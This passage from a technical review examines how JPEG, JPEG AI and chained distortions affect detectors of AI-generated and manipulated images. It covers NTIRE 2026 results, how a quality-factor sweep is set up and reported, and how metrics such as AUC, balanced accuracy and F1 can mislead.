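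The nine versions varied widely around these averages. At 1.0 BPP, four had a false alarm rate of 6% or less, but one flagged 97% of the real images as fake. That version also missed 95% of the fakes when they were JPEGs at QF 95, so its output depended largely on the file format.

Poor picture quality does not explain the false alarms. At 0.5 bits per pixel, the JPEG AI images scored 0.99 on MS-SSIM, a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical.

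Cannas and colleagues then retrained one detector with JPEG AI versions of 20% of its training images. Its false alarm rate fell from 78% to 41% at 0.25 BPP, and from 32% to 16% at 1.0 BPP, which matched its rate on images in their original format before retraining. However, it missed 19% of fakes in their original format, up from 15%. Under heavier JPEG AI compression, at 0.12 BPP, its false alarm rate was still 65%. The researchers suggest that a much larger share of JPEG AI training images might be necessary, but they did not test this.

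JPEG AI also disrupts the localisation of edits. The table gives pixel-level F1, averaged over several sets of edited images.

| Detector | Original format | JPEG AI, 1.0 BPP | JPEG AI, 0.12 BPP | JPEG, QF 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| MMFusion | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

In the example masks, the detectors missed parts of the edit and also marked untouched areas. The detector trained for social networks lost the least at 1.0 BPP, but its F1 halved at 0.12 BPP, so training on modelled platform noise did little to protect it from a different kind of codec.

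In a preliminary test of repeated JPEG AI compression, Cannas and colleagues found that a strong second compression can erase the traces of the first, as with ordinary JPEG. Later work, including *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025), examines traces that show an image was compressed with JPEG AI. Investigators could use these traces to decide when to distrust a "fake" verdict.

### Chains of distortions in the NTIRE 2026 image test

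NTIRE, an annual workshop on image restoration, held two competitions in 2026 for detectors that must withstand many kinds of processing. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2026) describes the one for fully generated images. The competition's dataset has 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators. The organisers matched the fakes to the real images in resolution, JPEG quality factor and other properties, which makes it harder for detectors to learn to rely on compression differences.

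Half of the test images went through a chain of one to five randomly chosen distortions, each at a random strength. The competition used 36 types of distortion in total, including blur, noise, cropping, colour changes and several kinds of compression. Participants received code for 12 of them. The final test sets added JPEG AI, repeated JPEG, JPEG combined with JPEG AI, JPEG 2000 and attempts to remove watermarks.

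Twenty teams submitted valid solutions. The organisers ranked them by AUC on the distorted images, averaged over a public and a hidden test set. The table shows six of the top nine.

| Place | Team | AUC, no added distortion | AUC, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| 6 | UESTC | 0.973 | 0.868 |
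| 8 | PSU | 0.923 | 0.841 |
| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

On clean images, Shallow Real was only 0.002 behind the winner, so clean images alone would hardly have distinguished the two detectors. On distorted images, Shallow Real rated a random real image as more likely to be fake than a random fake 16.6% of the time, six times as often as the winner. PSU did much worse than Shallow Real on clean images but still finished ahead of it.

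### The same design in the face-swap test

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes the other competition, which used cropped photographs of faces. The fakes came from face swapping and from reenactment, which changes a face's expression or pose. Organisers supplied only 1,000 training images but allowed teams to add public data. The training distortions included noise, JPEG, smoothing, resizing and colour changes. The public test added rarer distortions, such as converting the picture to black and white or laying a faint, enlarged copy over it.

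Teams had 24 hours to score the 1,000 public test images. The organisers then ran the leading entries themselves on 1,000 private images, with one more manipulation method and two more distortions, and used the results for the final ranking.

| Place | Team | AUC, public test | AUC, private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 2 | INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| 3 | AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 |

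AntInternational had the highest public score, but its score fell by 0.054 on the private images. With 500 real and 500 fake images, an AUC near 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.009, so the difference between the first two teams' public scores could be chance. AntInternational's drop is too large to be chance alone. The private test added new distortions and a new manipulation method, and either could have caused the drop.

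ShallowReal won with almost the same design that finished ninth in the image competition. Both versions adapt one DINOv3 model and train it on randomly resized images. A detector may therefore rank differently from one mixed-distortion test to another if the fakes and distortions change or its competitors have more training data.

### What the leading entries had in common

The strongest entries in both competitions started from large pretrained vision models, most often DINOv3, and trained them on heavily degraded images. Most also averaged the scores of several models. MICV combined six DINOv3 networks and trained them on millions of images, with distortions ranging from a single blur or compression to long chains. Ant International used two copies of the largest DINOv3 model, about a million training images and up to six distortions per image. Its system needed 78 gigabytes of graphics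 memory and processed about two images per second, so it would be expensive for a large platform to run.

Pretrained features alone were not enough to score well. In the face competition, the last of the 14 listed teams trained a single-layer classifier on a frozen, smaller DINOv3 model, using only the supplied images, and scored 0.600. This entry differed from the winner in model size, training data and its use of frozen weights, so its score does not show how much any one of these mattered.

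The same caution applies to the features that the winners shared. The entries differed in model size, extra data, averaging and training on distortions, so no team's result shows how much each contributed to its robustness. UESTC also used a wider range of distortions than the organisers supplied and averaged four models, but came sixth. *GlobalForge* (2026), a detector designed for chains of distortions, relies on the overall structure of an image instead of local generator traces.

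### Reading a score from mixed distortions

A mixed test can reveal failures that a quality-factor sweep would miss, because it includes combinations of operations and types of processing absent from training. It can also show that two detectors with nearly equal clean scores differ greatly on processed images, as Shallow Real and MICV did, but it cannot show why. The fall in Shallow Real's AUC from 0.995 to 0.834 could come from JPEG, JPEG AI, blur, noise, or an interaction that depends on their order.

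Examining the individual images afterwards would help only a little. The private image test had about 1,250 distorted images and 24 types of distortion, which allow 552 ordered pairs. If all chain lengths were equally common, each ordered pair of neighbouring steps would appear about five times, at varying strengths. That is far too few to measure the effect of a pair such as blur followed by JPEG. Measuring it requires the four-condition test described for median filtering.

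Pooling the distorted images also changes what AUC measures. Suppose a detector scores a fake at 0.9 and a real image at 0.5 after a mild chain, and another fake at 0.4 and another real image at 0.1 after a harsh chain. Within each chain the fake scores higher, so AUC is 1. In the pooled set, the fake at 0.4 ranks below the real image at 0.5, so one of the four fake-real pairs is in the wrong order and AUC is 0.75. The detector can still tell real from fake after either chain, but its scores are not comparable between them. This is a weakness when an image's history is unknown, but it needs a different remedy from lost evidence. Reporting AUC separately for each number of distortions, alongside the pooled figure, would help distinguish the two problems.

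## How a quality-factor test is set up

A quality-factor sweep changes only the JPEG setting, because a test that mixes many distortions cannot show which one made a detector fail. The tester saves the same images at several quality factors, scores every copy with the same detector and compares the results. Small choices in the setup can reverse the outcome. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found that one detection score improved under JPEG when they resized the images and got worse when they did not.

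### The sweep step by step

The tester first fixes the detector, including its weights, its threshold and the way it resizes or crops an image, because choosing any of these after seeing the test results inflates the score. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Look Closer* by training a network on small image patches and saving many versions of it. The version that did best on GenImage scored 68.03% on Chameleon, while the version that did best on Chameleon itself scored 71.29%. Part of the gap may be a real difference between the versions, but reporting only the higher figure means using the test images to choose the detector.

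A test should use the same photographs and fakes at every quality factor, so that differences between images are not mistaken for effects of compression. It also needs enough fakes from each generator to score detectors on that generator separately. With 100 fakes and 800 photographs, an AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.023, so two detectors whose AUCs differ by 0.01 or 0.02 on that generator may be equally good.

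The tester then equalises the images' compression history to guard against a compression shortcut. Ideally, the test starts with never-compressed photographs and lossless fakes. Such photographs are scarce, so many testers instead save both real and fake images at the same high quality factor. This makes the latest compression the same for both classes but does not remove traces of earlier ones.

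Next, the tester saves a copy of every image at each quality factor, always starting from the original. Making the QF 80 copy from the QF 90 copy would test repeated compression instead. The tester also keeps one set of images with no added JPEG compression as the baseline.

The loss does not grow evenly as the quality factor (QF) falls, so the spacing of the test points matters. A sweep from QF 90 down in steps of ten has only one point in the range where the ±2 checkerboard survives in flat blocks. Closely spaced points between about QF 70 and QF 95, the usual range for JPEGs found online, are more informative than extra points below 50.

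The tester saves the image as a JPEG before the detector resizes and crops it, as would happen in use. Shrinking an image after the save averages out much of the JPEG error. If the tester shrinks the image first and then saves it at the same quality factor, the detector receives the full error, including the 8-pixel block grid.

Finally, the tester scores every copy. Storing each image's score, not just the average, lets the tester compute other metrics later, which is useful because the choice of metric affects which kinds of damage the test can reveal.

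### Five sweeps from 2026

Recent papers apply this setup to very different detectors. *RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that measures how far an image's DINOv3 features move when a network slightly alters the pixels. *TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) trains a face-manipulation detector on face swaps and on real frames partly rebuilt or blended with altered copies. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents MAFL, a CLIP-based detector that learns to ignore features specific to one generator. The continual-learning study by Wang and colleagues updates a CLIP-based detector as new generators appear.

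The table gives their settings and those of Zhou and Wang. The third column shows the quantization step for the finest brightness pattern at the mildest and harshest quality factors, assuming libjpeg's tables.

| Study | Quality factors | Finest step | Blur (σ in pixels) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RA-Det | 95, 90, 85 | 10 to 30 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 | Accuracy and average precision |
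| Zhang and colleagues, MAFL | 90, 80, 70 | 20 to 59 | "Parameters" 1, 2, 3 | Accuracy and average precision |
| Wang and colleagues, continual learning | 90 to 30 in seven steps | 20 to 164 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean average precision |
| Zhou and Wang, audit | 70, 50 | 59 to 99 | None | AUC |
| Yermakov and colleagues, TwinD | 80, 60, 40, 20, 10 | 40 to 255 | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 3.0 | AUC per video |

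No quality factor appears in all five sweeps. RA-Det's harshest setting, QF 85, is milder than TwinD's mildest, QF 80, so "robust to JPEG" refers to a different, non-overlapping range in each. In other 2026 studies, Jiang and colleagues used QF 90, 75 and 50 for *DailyBench*, and Ricker and colleagues went from QF 100 down to QF 10.

Three of the sweeps include QF 80, but their results at that setting can't be compared. TwinD's score is a video-level AUC for face videos, averaged over 19 datasets. The continual-learning study averages over 20 image generators, and its collection includes four whose images were already JPEGs, so any sweep compresses those images a second time. MAFL's blur "parameter" could be σ or the size of the filter window, and a σ of 3 blurs far more than a 3×3 window does.

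A shared baseline doesn't solve the problem either. UniFD, the classifier on CLIP features, appears in the sweeps for RA-Det, MAFL and the continual-learning detector. Its average precision before compression was similar in the RA-Det comparison (89.73) and the MAFL one (91.56), but these scores came from different detectors tested on different generators. The RA-Det comparison used a UniFD trained on images from ProGAN, and the MAFL comparison used one trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and VQDM.

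Each of the four papers that propose a detector reports that its own detector did best in its own sweep. Each result may be correct for its settings. A reader choosing a detector for QF 75 would have to run the test again, especially as the RA-Det, MAFL and continual-learning papers plot their sweeps without tabulating the values.

### A full description and an incomplete one

The TwinD paper gives a short but detailed description of its test setup. Yermakov and colleagues compressed the cropped faces with Pillow, the standard Python imaging library, at the five quality factors in the table, before each detector's own resizing. They applied one kind of damage at one strength at a time. For Gaussian blur, they give σ and the formula for the window width, 2⌈3σ⌉ + 1, where the half-brackets mean rounding up, so a σ of 3 uses a 19×19 window.

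A small window cuts off the tails of the Gaussian blur's bell curve. At σ = 3, a 5×5 window leaves weights with a standard deviation of only about 1.4 pixels, less than half the stated value. Two papers that both report "blur with σ = 3" could therefore have applied quite different amounts of smoothing if their windows differed in size.

TwinD's training included random JPEG compression at QF 40 to 100 and, for a tenth of the training pairs, blur with σ up to 2. The tests at QF 80, 60 and 40 are therefore within the training range, while those at QF 20 and 10 are outside it. TwinD had the highest average AUC at every setting except the strongest noise, where it tied with the next best detector. Its lead also narrowed under weaker noise and downscaling; its training included neither noise nor downscaling.

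Two details limit what the sweep can predict. Most of the test material is video, so the frames had usually gone through a video codec before the JPEG compression. The test also compresses only the face crop, which starts a new block grid at the crop's corner, whereas a person who posts a screenshot compresses the whole frame. The description of the JPEG test doesn't specify the colour sampling, though Pillow normally follows libjpeg's default.

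The patch-based detector in *Look Closer* scored 93.43% on 16 generators without added processing and 80.71% after JPEG compression. Zhang and colleagues could not find the test script or determine the quality factor from their surviving records, so they do not assign the figures to either QF 90 or QF 95.

The result is hard to interpret without the quality factor. At QF 95, a loss of almost 13 points would mean that the detector fails under compression that few people would notice. At QF 90, the finest brightness step is twice as large. The ranking is also uncertain, because the competing detectors' scores come from older tables and not from new runs under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues deserve credit for stating both limitations plainly.

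### One score, two opposite trends

Zhou and Wang audited detectors that need no training on fakes. These detectors compute a score from an existing model, and the user only has to choose a threshold. The test set had 1,500 images from GenImage, with 800 photographs and 100 fakes from each of seven generators. Zhou and Wang saved every image as a JPEG with Pillow at quality factors 70 and 50 and measured AUC.

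Zhou and Wang's main score follows AEROBLADE, a method that passes an image through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt copy. Generated images should be easier to rebuild, so a small difference counts as evidence of a fake. The method measures this difference by comparing the two images' features inside an ordinary image network. Zhou and Wang tried both AlexNet and VGG-16 as this network.

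They also tried two ways of preparing the images. One resizes the shorter side to 512 pixels and crops the centre. The other keeps the native resolution and crops the centre to at most 512 pixels.

| Network | Preparation | No added JPEG | QF 70 | QF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Resized | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| AlexNet | Native | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG-16 | Resized | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
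| VGG-16 | Native | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

With AlexNet, the AUC rose by 0.022 under JPEG on resized images and fell by 0.042 at native resolution. The two versions were almost equal before compression, so this difference could not have been predicted from the uncompressed results. Replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 also raised the AUC on resized images by 0.085, a larger gain than many papers report for a new method.

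The effects for individual generators can be larger than the averages show. With VGG-16 and no added JPEG, the AUC was higher with resizing than without it for BigGAN's images (0.911 versus 0.528) but lower for Midjourney's (0.834 versus 0.989).

Zhou and Wang suspected that the improvement under JPEG came partly from GenImage's use of different file formats for real and fake images. These scores are computed without training, so they cannot reflect a learned compression shortcut. The difference in formats can still distort a quality-factor sweep, because saving an image as JPEG changes a photograph that is already a JPEG less than it changes an uncompressed fake.

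To correct for this, they saved all the images at QF 95 before making the QF 70 and QF 50 copies. They report these results only for resized images.

| Network | QF 95 only | QF 95, then 70 | QF 95, then 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16 | 0.835 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

The correction halved AlexNet's rise, from 0.022 to 0.011, mostly because the baseline went up by 0.009. The QF 50 score changed by only 0.002. With 700 fakes and 800 photographs, an AUC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.013. Differences between scores on copies of the same images are less noisy, but Zhou and Wang give no confidence intervals, and changes this small may be partly chance.

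The remaining rise of 0.011 came from one generator, BigGAN. The AUC for its images rose from 0.879 at QF 95 to 0.979 at QF 50. Each generator supplied 100 fakes, so the overall AUC is the average of the seven generators' AUCs, and BigGAN's gain alone adds 0.014 to it. The AUCs for the other six fell by about 0.004 on average. VGG-16 had the same anomaly, with BigGAN's AUC rising from 0.934 to 0.984, but larger losses on the other generators hid it in the overall figure.

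Zhou and Wang attribute the anomaly to how BigGAN's small images interact with compression once enlarged. GenImage's BigGAN pictures are 128 pixels wide, so resizing them to 512 pixels would turn each 8-pixel JPEG block into a 32-pixel one. Such large, smooth blocks may be easy for an autoencoder to rebuild, which would push the fakes' scores further toward fake. Nobody has tested that explanation, but the native-resolution results support a role for resizing, since those images had the same imbalance in file formats and their AUC still fell under JPEG.

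The correction at QF 95 is also incomplete. Most of the photographs were already JPEGs at QF 96, so they now have the histogram peaks of double compression, which the fakes lack.

The audit covered a second score, modelled on a method called RIGID, which adds noise to an image and measures how much its DINOv2 features change. The method is based on the assumption that photographs change less than fakes. At the noise level used for the JPEG test, the overall AUC was fairly stable, at 0.692 without added compression, 0.673 at QF 70 and 0.677 at QF 50. However, the AUC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was about 0.41, so the score tended to rank photographs as more fake than that model's images, and stability under JPEG means little in that case. The AUC for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose to 0.534 with a fifth of the noise and fell to 0.149 with six times the noise.

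Zhou and Wang varied the noise only on images without added JPEG, so it is unclear whether compression shifts the noise level at which the direction flips. Their audit also covers only one benchmark and two quality factors, with no generators newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its contemporaries. It shows how much ordinary implementation choices can change a result, but the exact figures may not carry over to other images.

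### Encoders, tables and colour

Whether a trace survives at a given quality setting can depend on the software. Pillow uses libjpeg's tables, but Photoshop's quality 80 is close to libjpeg's QF 91. At that setting, the quantization step for the finest brightness detail is about 18, compared with 40 at libjpeg's QF 80. The ±2 checkerboard in a flat block would therefore survive saving at 80 in Photoshop but vanish in Pillow.

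Encoders can also differ in how they round. Mozilla's encoder, mozjpeg, trades off file size against error and may zero out a coefficient that ordinary rounding would keep. Two files with identical quantisation tables can therefore contain different amounts of fine detail.

Colour sampling affects some traces even more. At any quality factor, libjpeg's default setting erases a checkerboard that exists only in a colour channel. If the encoder keeps every colour value, a ±2 pattern survives in flat blocks down to QF 87, as it does in the brightness channel. A detector that uses colour traces could therefore pass at QF 95 when every colour value is kept and fail at QF 95 under libjpeg's default.

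Some software changes the colour sampling partway through a sweep. By default, ImageMagick keeps the full colour resolution above quality 90 and reduces it at lower settings. A sweep from 95 to 80 would then change both the colour sampling and the quantisation, so a sudden drop in accuracy between the first points might have little to do with the quantisation steps.

Testers can avoid most of this uncertainty by publishing the quantisation tables and sampling factors from one output file per setting. With these values, another laboratory can reproduce the compression in different software, apart from differences in rounding.

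### Compressing photographs, fakes or both

The standard sweep saves real and fake images at the same quality factor, which can hide a compression shortcut, as the BIAS-ID experiments showed. For example, a hypothetical detector might wrongly flag 40% of uncompressed photographs but only 5% of those saved at QF 80, and catch 95% of uncompressed fakes but only 45% of those saved at QF 80.

| Photographs | Fakes | Balanced accuracy |
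|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | No JPEG | 77.5% |
| QF 80 | QF 80 | 70% |
| No JPEG | QF 80 | 52.5% |
| QF 80 | No JPEG | 95% |

A standard sweep includes only the first two rows, which suggest a mild loss of 7.5 points. The other two rows show that the result depends heavily on which class is compressed.

Compressing only the fakes, as in the third row, imitates a comparison between a forgery that has circulated online and an original photograph. In the control with real faces, only the photographs are compressed, which helps distinguish a detector's reliance on a shortcut from the loss of manipulation traces.

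Testing every combination of compression settings for photographs and fakes takes no extra computation. A detector scores one image at a time, so its score for a photograph does not depend on how the tester compressed the fakes. Seven quality factors and an uncompressed baseline give eight sets of scores for photographs and eight for fakes, which can be combined into 64 pairings. A standard sweep already produces all these scores but leaves out most of the pairings.

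Varying a second operation, such as blur, requires more computation. Yermakov and colleagues tested 17 settings: five strengths each of JPEG, blur and noise, and two of downscaling. Their 19 datasets contain about 166,000 videos and images, with up to 32 frames per video. They left one strong detector out of this test because its released code ran 15 times slower than theirs. Testing every pairing of their JPEG and blur strengths would have added 25 settings. The smaller design suggested for median filtering, which uses a single filter strength, would have added only five.

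### What a report must state

A reader needs the following details to repeat a sweep or to compare it with another:

- the detector's weights, how the testers chose them, and the compression and blur in its training
- the number of photographs and of fakes from each generator, their file formats, and any step that equalised their compression history
- the JPEG software and version, every quality factor, the colour sampling, and the quantisation tables if they are not libjpeg's
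- whether the testers compressed photographs, fakes or both, and whether each copy came from the original image
- the position of the compression relative to resizing and cropping, with the image size at each stage
- the σ and window size of any blur, and whether it came before or after the JPEG save
- the metric, any threshold, and a table of results for each generator at each quality factor, including the uncompressed baseline

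## How the results of a quality-factor test are scored

In a quality-factor sweep, the detector gives every image one score at each setting, and the tester has to reduce thousands of scores to a few numbers. Compression can shift the scores without changing their order, which affects accuracy at a fixed threshold but not AUC. It can also change the order, which affects both.

### Shifted scores and lost ranking

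This table uses invented scores. Before compression, detectors A and B give the same scores to five fakes and five photographs, and neither makes an error at a threshold of 0.5. Saving the images at QF 70 affects the two detectors differently.

| | Scores of the fakes | Scores of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, no JPEG | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| A, QF 70 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
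| B, QF 70 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.70, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 |

At QF 70 both detectors have a balanced accuracy of 60%. Detector A labels four of the five fakes real, but its AUC is still 1 because every fake scores higher than every photograph. Lowering its threshold to 0.25 would remove all of its errors on the compressed images. Detector B labels two fakes real and two photographs fake, and its AUC is 0.6. No threshold would raise its balanced accuracy above 60%.

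Real detectors can have the same gap between the two metrics. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which introduces the detector CuRe, reports that a competing detector, DRCT, has an AUC of 99.4 out of 100 on DALL-E 2 images but a balanced accuracy of only 68.2%. DRCT ranks these images almost perfectly, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

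### Missed fakes and false alarms

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 60% may never flag a real photograph but miss 80% of fakes, or it may make both errors often. The difference matters because fakes are usually rare. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector that catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real photographs will flag 800 fakes and 4,950 photographs. If compression raises the false-alarm rate to 10% and the detector still catches 80% of fakes, balanced accuracy drops only from 87.5% to 85%, but wrongly flagged photographs double to 9,900.

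Ordinary JPEG compression usually makes detectors miss fakes, but it can also make them flag real images. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) tested face-swap detectors on images saved at quality factors from 95 to 10. The AUC of one detector, SBI, fell as compression increased, while two others, FF and MAT, came to score all compressed images as fake. A table showing only the share of fakes caught would give FF and MAT 100%, even though they flagged the real images too.

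To measure false alarms properly, a tester sets the threshold on separate authentic photographs, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them, and keeps it fixed at every quality factor. If the detector then flags 1% of authentic photographs at QF 90 and 20% at QF 50, a user cannot rely on the 5% figure, whatever the AUC. Many papers instead report the share of fakes caught "at 5% false alarms" from a new ROC curve at each quality factor, which amounts to using the test labels to choose a new threshold each time.

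Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, distinguish between these two kinds of figure. They built a detector of AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews, chose every threshold on validation images and applied it unchanged to the test images. Because only about 9% of their images were fake, their main metric was average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that are flagged. Random guessing scores about 0.09 on their test set and 0.5 on a balanced one, so average precision can't be compared between sets with different shares of fakes.

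One model, trained on fakes re-encoded as WebP to match the real photographs, scored 0.9976 on test images prepared the same way. On fakes in their original JPEG format, it scored 0.673 and caught only 24.7% of them at the threshold chosen on validation images.

Kuturin and colleagues put 3,000 images through eight encoding histories, from a single WebP save to JPEG at QF 50, and scored them with their final model. The median image's score moved by only 0.0001 across the eight histories, yet 33.0% of the images, and 59.1% of the fakes, crossed the threshold under at least one of them. The median shift therefore doesn't show how many verdicts are unstable. A tester who has stored every score can count the changed verdicts without running the detector again.

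### Thresholds fitted to clean or compressed images

In the invented example, a threshold of 0.25 works for detector A's compressed images but wrongly flags two of the five uncompressed photographs. A threshold of 0.32 gives one error on each set. No single threshold is right for both sets, but a user who receives images with unknown histories needs one.

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, measured how much accuracy a better threshold can recover. They left nine published detectors unchanged and added a constant to each one's raw output, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. They chose the constant using about 100 labelled images from the test data, apparently separately for each test set. The table gives the accuracy of four of the detectors, in per cent, averaged over 16 generators.

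| Detector | Default threshold, no JPEG | Default threshold, QF 90 | Fitted threshold, no JPEG | Fitted threshold, QF 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 86.77 | 76.19 | 94.56 | 89.19 |
| AIDE | 92.80 | 60.22 | 94.42 | 75.61 |
| UniFD | 78.43 | 71.65 | 86.35 | 80.78 |
| LGrad | 77.45 | 50.00 | 79.56 | 56.32 |

RINE lost 10.6 points at QF 90 with the default threshold but only 5.4 with a fitted threshold in both conditions, so about half of the apparent damage came from a badly placed threshold. Fitting reduced AIDE's loss from 32.6 points to 18.8. LGrad, which analyses image gradients, still lost 23 points after fitting, so compression probably mixed up its ranking of real and fake images, as it did for detector B.

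The fitted results are a best case, because they assume that the user has labelled images from the same generators with the same compression. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that needs no labels and looks for the balance point of the scores. It came close to the labelled version for many detectors, but on BigGAN images from GenImage it lowered CNNSpot's accuracy from 49.98% to 38.07%. It could also go wrong where fakes are rare, because almost all the scores would then come from photographs.

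Scoring a detector with a threshold fixed on clean images shows the performance a user gets without adjustment. Refitting the threshold at each quality factor shows how much of the loss adjustment could recover, so a sweep that reports both results roughly separates the recoverable loss from the rest. Operators can make some of this adjustment by reading the quantisation table in each file, though earlier saves can still shift the scores.

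### Scoring the marking of edited regions

Pixel-level F1 and average precision differ in the same way as accuracy and AUC. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 falls if compression lowers all of a network's pixel scores, while average precision falls only if edited pixels drop below untouched ones in the ranking. In at least seven of the 24 recompression settings that Kwon and colleagues tried, CAT-Net had the highest average precision but not the highest F1 at the fixed threshold.

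The two kinds of metric can also rank networks differently when no compression is applied. In *OCBI* (2026), a new localisation network had an average F1 0.43 points higher than a retrained baseline on five sets of clean images, but its AUC was 0.08 points lower.

Pixel-level AUC is a poor substitute for average precision when the edits are small. *IMDL-BenCo* (2024), a benchmark and shared codebase for localisation, warns that AUC is overestimated in this field. Suppose an image has a million pixels, 10,000 of them edited, and a network marks 8,000 of the edited pixels and 50,000 untouched ones. The mask's AUC is 0.87 because the wrongly marked pixels are only 5% of the untouched ones. Its F1 is only 0.24 because most of the pixels it marks were not edited.

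F1 can be computed in several ways, and some give a nonzero score to a detector that finds nothing. If 10% of an image's pixels are edited and a network marks no pixels after compression, its ordinary F1 is 0. The "macro" version, which averages the F1 of edited and untouched pixels, gives 0.47. The "weighted" version, which weights the two F1 scores by the number of pixels in each group, gives 0.85. *IMDL-BenCo* recommends the ordinary version for this reason.

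The permuted F1 that Kwon and colleagues use has a similar flaw because it can score a mask's inverse instead of the mask. The inverse of an empty mask marks every pixel, which scores 2s/(1 + s) when a share s of the image is edited, or 0.18 in this example. Three of the older methods in their comparison scored 4.24, 4.25 and 4.26 out of 100 on GRIP, probably because all three marked almost no pixels. In a quality-factor sweep, permuted F1 would level off at 2s/(1 + s) and could make a failed network look stable.

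The score also depends on how F1 is combined across images. Kwon and colleagues compute F1 for each image and then average, whereas *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) pools the pixels of the whole dataset. Suppose a network marks exactly the 100,000 edited pixels in one image and marks nothing in another, which has 1,000 edited pixels. The per-image average is 0.5 and the pooled F1 is 0.995. If compression hides small edits first, pooled F1 will fall very little when the network misses them.

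### One published sweep, summarised three ways

CuRe trains a network to estimate the proportions in which a real and a generated image have been randomly blended. The researchers then freeze the network and train a small classifier on part of its output. They tested CuRe and four competitors on AIGIBench, which has 84,000 real and 84,000 generated images in 20 sets. Each detector kept the same weights and decision rule throughout. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 20 sets.

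| Detector | QF 100 | QF 90 | QF 70 | QF 50 | QF 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD (UnivFD in the paper) | 74.70 | 72.19 | 73.22 | 70.64 | 64.78 |
| DRCT | 73.40 | 72.00 | 71.09 | 67.73 | 64.71 |
| DDA | 85.00 | 82.00 | 77.23 | 74.17 | 70.53 |
| GAPL | 91.30 | 89.14 | 85.78 | 81.87 | 74.68 |
| CuRe | 92.80 | 93.09 | 92.74 | 91.72 | 90.43 |

The QF 100 figures are probably the uncompressed baseline, not results for images saved at QF 100, because they are identical to the paper's results without added compression and all five end in a zero.

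Three common summaries of such a sweep are the drop from the mildest to the harshest setting, the mean over all settings, and the share of above-chance performance that remains. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the share kept at QF 30 is:

share kept = (accuracy at QF 30 − 50) / (accuracy at QF 100 − 50)

For GAPL this is 24.68/41.30, or about 60%.

| Detector | Drop (points) | Mean of five settings (%) | Above-chance share kept |
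|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 9.92 | 71.1 | 60% |
| DRCT | 8.69 | 69.8 | 63% |
| DDA | 14.47 | 77.8 | 59% |
| GAPL | 16.62 | 84.6 | 60% |
| CuRe | 2.37 | 92.2 | 94% |

GAPL and UniFD lost the same proportion of their accuracy above chance. GAPL looks more fragile because it had the largest drop in points, but it started 41 points above chance, compared with 25 for UniFD. GAPL was also more accurate at every setting, and its 74.68% at QF 30 nearly matched UniFD's 74.70% on uncompressed images. GAPL is the better choice of the two at any of these quality factors.

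The equal shares depend on where the sweep ends. At QF 50, UniFD kept 84% of its above-chance performance and GAPL kept 77%, but at QF 90 UniFD kept 90% and GAPL kept 95%. The measure is also unreliable for weak detectors, because a fall from 52% to 51% counts as losing half of the above-chance performance. A drop or a share is useful for studying what compression does to a detector, but it should always appear next to the accuracy figures.

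The table also leaves out the separate error rates and the AUC for compressed images. GAPL's 16.62-point drop could therefore come from missed fakes, false alarms, a reduced ability to rank fakes above real images, or a shifted threshold that a small adjustment would correct.

### An outside check on CuRe

CuRe did best at every quality factor and on all three summary measures, but these figures come from CuRe's developers, who also chose the competitors. They retrained UniFD on CuRe's training images and ran DRCT, DDA and GAPL using each detector's published weights.

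Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, retested CuRe, GAPL and UniFD with the official code and weights. They took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 test sets and made four versions of every image: unprocessed, JPEG at QF 75, WebP at quality 80, and a simulation of three reposts on social platforms. They paired each version of the real images with each version of the generated images, giving 16 combinations. The table gives AUC out of 100, averaged over the 24 sets.

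| Detector | Mean of 16 pairings | Worst pairing |
|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 49.7 | 34.6 |
| GAPL | 77.6 | 45.7 |
| CuRe | 91.9 | 91.1 |

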